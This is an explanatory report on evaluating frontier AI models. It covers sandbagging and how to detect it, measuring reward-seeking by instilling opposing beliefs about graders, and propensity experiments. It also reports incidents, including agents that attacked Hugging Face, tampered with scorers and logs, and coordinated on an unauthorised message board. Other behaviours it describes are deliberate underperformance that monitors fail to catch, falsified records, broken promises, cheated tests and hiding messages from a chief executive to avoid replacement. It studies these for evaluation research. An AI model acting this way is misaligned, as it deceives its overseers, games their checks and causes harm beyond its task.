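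A third model, an internal research system, responded to signs that its environment was real, but not reliably. It stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint in the original run was partly luck. It never stopped when Anthropic swapped in a fictitious company, and always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real.

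These replays have limits. They begin mid-run, so the model may partly be continuing a course it had already taken. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Another limit is that other AI models did most of the grading.

Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The reason may be a gap in the tests rather than evaluation awareness, since Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Santos-Grueiro's first assumption applies here, because evaluators can only observe the situations they think to include. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to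 "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

It has since built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. A model that attacks only when it has good reason to think nothing is real would get the same result here as one that would wrongly convince itself that the open internet was a simulation.

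## Can testing show that a model lacks an ability?

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, contains such an argument. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty".

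Some uncertainty is unavoidable, because a failure is harder to interpret than a success. One success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, unless it guessed, found the answer or exploited the grader. A failure has at least four possible explanations:

- The model cannot do the task.
- The elicitation was poor. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance.
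- The test was faulty, like the software tests that rejected working code.
- The model was sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, cites evidence that routine settings, such as the randomness and maximum length of a model's answers, can change scores enough to reorder the best models. One of Anthropic's tests shows that an apparent inability can depend on the prompt. Mythos 5.1 had to take a particular action in 1% of runs. It never took the action in three versions of the test, each with 4,000 attempts, but it sometimes did when the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for producing one.

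Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. A model that lacks it always fails the test. A model that has it fails 20% of the time because of poor elicitation, 5% because the test is faulty and 5% because it is sandbagging. After a failure, the probability that the model lacks the ability is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 0.77.

If better elicitation cut the 20% to 2%, this would rise to 89%. Perfect elicitation would raise it only to 91%, because the other two explanations would remain.

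Occasionally, a very low score reveals an ability. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A model that scores 10 has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them, unless the answer key is wrong or the wrong options are unusually tempting.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small models instructed to underperform. A sequel, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that none of the 12 sets of results was significantly below chance. One model, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time, so simply counting how often it chose each letter would have raised suspicion. The sequel also warns that a more sophisticated model could reproduce a normal pattern of letters.

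### What an evaluator can rule out

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, studies the problem by comparing which inputs the evaluator and the model can tell apart. Each divides the possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and this division is called a partition.

Suppose an evaluator shows models photographs of birds and asks for the species. The evaluator can distinguish robins, wrens, swifts and swallows, but cannot tell males from females.

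| Model | What it can tell apart | What it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The four species | The correct species | Passes |
| B | The four species, and males from females | The correct species | Passes |
| C | Robins and wrens, but not swifts from swallows | "Swift" for both swifts and swallows | Fails on swallows |
| D | The same as B | The same as C | Fails on swallows |

Mahran assumes that a model's answer depends only on what the model perceives in the input. Each of B's eight groups lies inside one of the evaluator's four, so B can ignore the bird's sex and work out from what it perceives, x, which of the four groups, h(x), a photograph belongs to. B can then apply A's rule for answering, E, to that group and give the answer E(h(x)), which matches A's answer for every photograph.

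C cannot hide its weakness in the same way. Swifts and swallows look the same to it, so if it always gives the same answer, it will get one of them wrong. The evaluator has to show it both birds to be sure of catching this. If C instead guesses, saying "swift" with probability λ and "swallow" otherwise, it gets both right with probability λ(1 − λ), which is at most a quarter. With five photographs of each bird, its chance of getting all ten right is below 0.1%.

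A pass therefore shows that a model can distinguish at least the four species, but sets no upper limit on what else it can distinguish. A failure sets no upper limit either, because D behaves exactly like C. An evaluator who treated every failure as sandbagging would accuse C, which is honest, and clear B, even if B was hiding what it knew.

A second evaluator who could tell males from females would help a little. This evaluator could credit B with the same ability if B cooperated and demonstrated it, but could not distinguish B from A if B chose to fail in the same way as A. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. This applies the previous section's result about indistinguishable models to abilities.

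The theory is limited because telling inputs apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A model could tell swifts from swallows without knowing either bird's name. A program that only copies its input discriminates perfectly by Mahran's definition, because it treats every input differently, but it is competent at nothing else. Language models can also copy their prompts, and Mahran accepts that their wrong answers are therefore usually failures of competence, which the argument about C does not cover.

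Mahran also proves only that a suitable rule for answering exists, not that a model could find or follow it. D has to know which mistakes C would make and reproduce them throughout the test. This is easy with four birds but may be very hard with hundreds of programming problems. Evaluators should worry more about this theoretical possibility if real models can hide an ability well and often try to.

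### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the first of these questions by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared three honest models and two that it had trained to underperform. A blue team of the same size had to identify the underperforming models and the tests on which they underperformed. The red team could measure the two models' full performance, so the correct answer was known.

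The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses. The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and 80 in the second, when it could. To win, it had to assign each underperforming model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, assign each honest model no more than 50%, and provide clear evidence.

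| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Its first report described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". Because of the rules for winning, the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, so they are a poor guide to its real confidence. With only five models, someone flipping a coin for each would get one or none right 19% of the time.

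The individual mistakes are more informative. Yew appeared to be larger than the small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, but it was in effect a copy of that model. The blue team expected Yew to do better than the reference and became suspicious when it did not. The team erred because it overestimated how capable Yew should be, and evaluators of a new model also have to start by guessing how capable it should be.

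Taylor and colleagues assessed ten detection methods, three of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers (marked with an asterisk):

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying many prompts to raise scores | Some honest models improved as much as the underperforming ones |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in case it revealed something | Underperforming models incriminated themselves no more than honest ones |
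| Probes for deception in internal activity | Gave the right signal on Cedar, but also false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding random noise to the model's weights* | Scores rose more on sandbagged tests, but not consistently |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into interpretable features* | Found some suspicious features, but might also have produced false alarms |
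| Training on a correct solution from the same test | Restored full performance, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on solutions from other tests | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Did not raise any model's score |

The first three methods are black-box, meaning they use only a model's outputs. They did not reliably distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability, although they had done better in a trial game with simpler models. In that game, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest ones. Reading transcripts can therefore catch crude sandbagging, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

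White-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, were more promising but hard to trust. The deception probes were right about Cedar during the game, but the blue team did not rely on them because it was unsure what they were detecting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that probes vary between models and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

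Adding noise changes the model, so Mahran's result about behaviour does not cover it. The noise may disrupt whatever makes a model underperform before it destroys the ability. Mahran reports that Tice and colleagues tried this on models instructed to underperform, and scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. In the auditing game, the best score with noise averaged 9% above normal on tests where a model was underperforming and 4% above normal where it was not. That difference is too small and variable to show whether a particular model is sandbagging.

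### Training as a remedy

The most effective method was to train a model on one correct solution from the test. For each test, the blue team chose a problem that the model had struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on a stronger model's solution, and kept the version that improved most. This always raised Cedar's score above its known full performance. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

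But Oak had been hiding only 13 points on that test, so the gain was a poor measure of the hidden ability. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Keeping the best of several versions probably exaggerated small gains, because some of the variation between versions is luck. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, but the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the solution.

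Training is better at correcting for sandbagging than at detecting it. A gain of 10 points after training could come from removing sandbagging, improving poor elicitation or teaching the model something new, and an evaluator trying to detect sandbagging has to know which of these happened. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous the model could be doesn't need to know which, because the higher score is the relevant one in each case.

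Detecting sandbagging would still be useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways, that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model, and that correct solutions may be hard to produce for open-ended work such as research.

Whether training reveals a hidden ability also depends on the training task. Training Cedar on a science solution raised its score by 17 points on the hacking test and by 41 points at noughts and crosses, but training Oak on other tests had no effect on its hacking. A developer who trained a model only on harmless tasks could therefore miss a dangerous ability that the model was hiding selectively.

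It is unclear how far these results apply to a model that started sandbagging without anyone training it to. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, suggest that such a model might be easier to detect because it would have to reason about when and how to underperform. Its abilities might also be harder to elicit, because it could adapt to the evaluator's attempts. Another limitation is that both underperforming models in the main game came from the same original model.

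Researchers have since tried training without reliable solutions, and in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026), the supervisors were less capable than the model they were training. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that the underperforming model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which gave wrong answers in up to 90% of cases, and that the supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The team reliably restored performance in mathematics, science and programming by combining supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from grades. The combination makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model gives, and training on examples can produce some good answers from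 a model that otherwise never tries.

A summary of the study from MATS, a research training programme, adds that, crucially, the model must be unable to tell training from later use. Otherwise it can do well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. This is similar to the problem with recognisable tests, but less damaging to an estimate of ability, because if the model does well at any point, the evaluator has seen what it can do. The danger is that the model does well in training on harmless tasks and still holds back on the dangerous ones.

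Restored performance also does not show that a model has become more honest. In *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, scores recovered because training had damaged the model's ability to follow its instructions, including one to underperform, and not because the model had learned an aversion to sandbagging.

### Do current models sandbag unprompted?

Some evidence suggests that models can underperform without anyone telling them to. According to Mahran, Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appeared to underperform to protect a goal they had acquired in training. In a similar test by Tice and colleagues, Mistral Large was told to do its best but came across a developer's note that gave it a reason to score low. It underperformed, and removing a phrase about its answers being monitored restored its full performance. The scenarios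 in these tests were artificial, and the models are now old.

Developers have found little sign of sandbagging in recent models. Anthropic had another model grade 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's tests of dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader catches every case, this result implies with 95% confidence that sandbagging occurs in fewer than 0.4% of transcripts. If it catches only 2% of cases, the share could be almost a fifth.

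A detection rate as low as 2% is plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers instructed the model to underperform and hide it, then checked how often monitors noticed. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

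These results concern Astra's ability to hide sandbagging, not its tendency to sandbag. When the researchers told Astra to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to hide anything, they saw no attempt at concealment. Still, the results weaken the case for relying on transcripts. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's audits, which assume that a model that sandbags would at least sometimes reveal it in its visible reasoning. That assumption could fail just as models become capable enough for it to matter.

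Tests by outside groups leave the question open too. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

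A more direct approach is to give models a reason to sandbag on a harmless test. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers data-analysis questions after reading that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored well. Because the questions are safe, evaluators can also measure the model's ability without the threat, and a lower score with the threat would reveal a propensity to sandbag. If the score does not drop, the model may be cooperative, or it may not have believed the threat.

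### What a developer can claim

OpenAI's system card also contains the disputed claim that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. Researchers at OpenAI asked the model to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing programming work. They chose problems that Astra could solve only by reasoning at length, so a failure would not simply mean that it was bad at mathematics. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions noticed every time.

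The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls the claim unjustified. The experiment is good evidence that Astra, if it was trying, could not do this with the prompts OpenAI used. The experiment does not rule out that Astra chose to fail, or that it could succeed with better prompts or training.

Suppose a model still fails a test of some dangerous task after evaluators have tried many prompts and tools and trained it on correct solutions. The developer can claim that the model did not do the task under those conditions. To claim that it could not do the task after release, the developer needs further assumptions:

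- The test resembles the dangerous task, and the grader accepts any good solution.
- The elicitation was at least as effective as anything users will manage, including users who have months to experiment or can train the model themselves.
- The model cooperated, or the training would have overcome any sandbagging.

Training may also teach the model something the released version does not know. This possibility weakens evidence that the released version has an ability, but it makes a claim of inability more cautious, because the model failed even with the extra training.

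Evaluators can partly check the last assumption by repeating the procedure on a model trained to hide the same ability. If the procedure restores that model's known performance, a failure by the real model becomes stronger evidence of inability. In the earlier example, suppose strong elicitation cuts the chance of failure due to poor prompting to 2%, and training cuts the chance of failure due to sandbagging from 5% to 1%. The chance of a faulty test is still 5%. If the model fails, the probability that it lacks the ability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08), or about 93%, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether the test is faulty. The 1% is the hardest of these figures to justify, because it comes from models that researchers trained to sandbag, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently.

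## Can experiments reveal why a model scores well?

A model that is honest only to get a good grade may stop being honest when the grading stops or the grader makes mistakes, so developers have good reason to investigate a model's motives as well as its behaviour.

### Many motives fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how a machine might learn what people want by watching what they do. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

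The same difficulty arises with an AI model. Suppose a model faces a faulty test like the one in Vaid's experiments, and always reports the fault instead of cheating. Each row of this table fits its behaviour:

| Value of reporting | Value of cheating | How the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action it values most |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action it values least |
| 0 | 0 | Always reports, whatever the values |

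This model could be honest, as most people would conclude. It could also be a model that would rather cheat but always acts against its own preferences, or one that has no preference and reports faults by habit. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. This is because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour.

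Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Adding one short step to that program, applying p to R, produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a short program can also build each row of the table from the behaviour, so all three rows are about as simple as a pair can be. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes. Reversing both the values and the planner in that account gives another of similar length. These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

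Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add an assumption that observations cannot supply. For AI models, a natural assumption is that a model tends to choose actions it expects to serve its goals. This rules out a model that is perfectly bad at achieving its goals. It does not settle whether the model reports faults out of honesty, out of habit or to get a better grade, but with this assumption an experiment can help distinguish these explanations.

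Suppose the log-odds that the model reports the fault are a + g when it believes the grader rewards reporting, and a − g when it believes the grader rewards passing the test. Here g is the pull of the grader's approval, and a is everything else that favours reporting. If the model believes the grader rewards reporting and reports 95% of the time, then a + g = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. That fits a model that ignores the grader (g = 0) and a model that cares about nothing else (a = 0). Changing the model's belief gives another equation, which is enough to solve for both:

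| Reporting rate after the belief changes | a | g |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 5% | 0 | 2.94 |

The experiment identifies g, but a still combines honesty, habit and any wish to please the user. Separating those would take further changes, just as the droplet test needed one change for each input.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment of this kind by Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, with details in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be a program that scores the model in training, an evaluator's judge or a monitor that watches the model in use.

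Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the easiest way to change a model's belief about it, but a capable model may suspect a trick. In one of the team's trials, a model's behaviour looked like loyalty to users, but it was seeking reward. It reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on invented news articles, academic papers, company style guides and other documents written as if some false claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. Most experiments concerned matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to build a list in one line (a comprehension) or over several lines with a loop. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how models respond to it, because a model might have copied a described response without caring about the grader.

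Teaching a model a single belief would not be enough to show why it scores well. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may want the grade, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it through documents that European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Behaviour in these trials changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the changes whom a model was trying to please.

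The solution was to give each copy of a model two conflicting beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader prefers them, minus the rate in the copy whose grader prefers loops. Invented figures show how it works:

| What decides the model's style | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
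|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Its own taste for comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A gap of zero does not prove that a model ignores the grader. The model may care equally about both sides, or it may not recall the documents while it works, which was common in some test environments. A positive gap is easier to interpret, but it does not show why the model wants approval. A model that valued good grades for their own sake would produce the same gap as one that wanted them only to avoid further training.

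### How the gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3. All four came from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of these four authorities on three matters of coding style, in both directions.

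On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew against all three rivals between the earliest checkpoint and the latest. Gaps within pairs that excluded the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

Later checkpoints might have remembered the documents better, which would have made an existing preference for the grader more visible. A model with no preference between users and EU law would still have shown a gap near zero, so the flat comparisons do not rule out this explanation. Højmark and colleagues examined it separately, along with others such as longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounted for the growth.

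They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
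|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The switch in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A test that tempted the model to falsify records gave a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so a belief about the grader did not turn an honest model into a liar. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The result is still troubling, since it suggests that a model could keep its promises in a test mainly because it thinks the test rewards promise-keeping. It does not show how the released o3 would behave, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

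### Checking the method on models with known motives

The method could be biased towards the grader, perhaps because models remember documents about graders better. To check, Højmark and colleagues made three model organisms from the open model gpt-oss-120b, training one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps favoured the authority each model was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model, for example, had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users. But on three other evaluations, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

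The team blames the training of that model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role less reliably than the other two. But a method biased towards the grader would give the same result. The user-pleasing version had moved towards users compared with the original model, as it should have. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than for judging a single model, because a constant bias would cancel out. The trend in o3 is thus better supported than any claim about how strongly a particular checkpoint seeks reward.

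A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. After this training, gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

A model can learn a specific way to cheat, such as always skipping difficult tests, without learning a general tendency to seek reward. That trick alone would not affect its choice between comprehensions and loops. The rise to 86 points suggests that the model had learned something broader than a few tricks, but two models are too few to show how well the gap tracks reward-seeking in general.

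### Changing the situation instead of the belief

Few evaluators can fine-tune dozens of copies of a leading model. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) instead changed features of the test environment, which is possible with any model that an evaluator can prompt. They argue that how a behaviour changes is more informative than how often it occurs overall. If a model resists shutdown in a test, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the prompt may be one that could have pushed it into almost anything. Removing only the threat of shutdown from the prompt helps to separate these explanations.

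The study covered 23 models and 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features at random and independently of each other. They called six of them strategic because they should matter to an agent that plans ahead to achieve its goals. These included whether the model's goals conflict with people's, whether it faces replacement and whether the bad action would work. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the amount of irrelevant text and the date.

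From 628,653 samples, Järviniemi and colleagues estimated

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))),

where P is the probability of an action that people would disapprove of, b is a baseline for each model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much each group improved the fit to the data. Suppose the strategic features alone improve the log-likelihood by 60, the others alone improve it by 50, and all 12 together improve it by 100. The strategic features contribute 60 if they are added first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they are added last. The average is 55, or 55% of the total. In the real data, the strategic features' share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. It did not clearly rise or fall as models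 became more capable.

Giving a model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, had some of the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where one of these features had a clear effect, it made bad actions more common. Whether the bad action would work had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not acting for the sake of the consequences. But the prompts often indicated only subtly whether the action would work, and the researchers did not systematically check whether the models believed it.

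Implying that people would review the model's actions also had weak and inconsistent effects, which seems hard to reconcile with reward-seeking. But the two studies may not conflict, because Järviniemi and colleagues put their cues in the prompts of released models, while Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to change the beliefs of checkpoints that had no safety training.

A large effect can have an innocent cause. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Three Claude 4.5 models almost always complied unless their goals conflicted with the user's. When there was a conflict, they often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation. This appears in the regression as a strong effect of goal conflict, but the transcripts do not suggest that the models were pursuing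 goals of their own.

Tuning a scenario in advance can also create a false effect. Bad actions were so rare in the first versions of these environments that Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise them to produce more. If someone keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat never mattered. This is because the rewriting found a wording that happened to work with the threat included. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning on random combinations of features. Their environments are still unusual, and they accept that their method provides no direct evidence about how a model makes its decisions.

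### What a model writes about its reasons

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals its motives directly, but not always. Højmark and colleagues describe a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. But in their tests of two checkpoints, the models wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any written reasoning about graders.

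In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked "metagaming" through part of o3's training. The term covers any reasoning about rewards or oversight that are not part of the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, since in one test the length stayed about the same. The model also came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to spot these words.

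More reasoning about graders did not always come with worse behaviour. In one test, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, it wrote about a wider range of things that might earn reward, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they could not tell why it took those actions just by reading its reasoning.

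The released version of o3, which had also received safety training, differed from the last of these checkpoints in opposite ways on two tests:

| Test | Reasoning about graders | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | Fell from 54.9% to 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a bad outcome | Rose from 23.5% to 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the records test had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write about graders.

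Penalising a model for writing about graders might make it mention them less often even if it still takes them into account, so counting those mentions could falsely suggest an improvement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against the written reasoning may only make a model better at avoiding detection. They are instead using the reasoning that models still write openly to check other detection methods.

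Even a model's stated motive may have little effect on what it does next. *Why do models task game*, a study of models that pretend to have completed tasks, gave DeepSeek v4 Pro a programming problem that it could fully pass only by cheating. The model often wrote that it wanted to pass just before deciding to cheat. When the researchers made it continue without such a statement, the cheating rate fell by only about 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The model usually reached the same decision another way, for instance by rereading the rule that a single failed test meant no reward.

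Actions can be better evidence of a motive, especially when they continue after another possible motive has been satisfied. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, including six days at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

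Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings explains that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents helped each other on an unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to continue, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

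This conclusion rests on a reconstruction of events. An experiment could rerun the test with a full explanation of the scoring and check whether the agents still attacked. The agents also read each other's messages, so their 700 decisions to join were not independent.

### Pursuit of reward or leftover habits?

Researchers and users have argued online about what such behaviour shows. One side thinks reinforcement learning has taught models to pursue reward flexibly, by working out what a grader rewards and changing tactics when the criteria change. The other side thinks much of the bad behaviour people see in ordinary use consists of habits that earned reward in training and now appear whether or not they are rewarded. A model that pursues reward could find new ways to fool a grader, whereas habits should be easier to predict and work around.

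The case for habits starts from everyday use. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Yet some people who program with this model every day say they never see it cheat. If it treated every request as a graded task, it would waste a lot of effort looking for graders that did not exist. Verbal tics also support the case for habits. A model may keep using a phrase after the user has explained why it is annoying and the model has agreed. A model flexibly trying to please the user would stop.

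In everyday use, however, people who leave agents to work alone for hours on difficult tasks report more cheating than people who supervise them closely.

The experiments with invented beliefs are strong evidence for the flexible view, at least in coding. The o3 checkpoints could not have formed a habit of following the graders' preferences described in those documents, because Højmark and colleagues made the preferences up and taught opposite ones to different copies.

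*Why do models task game* provides more evidence of flexibility. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, but the automatic test of both requirements was not working. In 2 of 77 runs, the model spoiled the charts to meet the time limit, noted that nothing would catch this, and submitted the work as finished. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before the decision. The cheating disappeared when they added a notice that the test was working again. A notice that the test was still broken had little effect, so simply being reminded of the test does not explain the result.

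DeepSeek also adapted to the kind of grader it expected. When it had to set up an automatic check of every file in a project that already contained 258 errors, it avoided fixing them all in 69 of 100 runs, usually by checking only some of the files. Mentioning a grader made such shortcuts less common, but mentioning a simple text-matching script had less effect than mentioning a senior engineer. When told about the script, the model often guessed which text it would look for and included that text.

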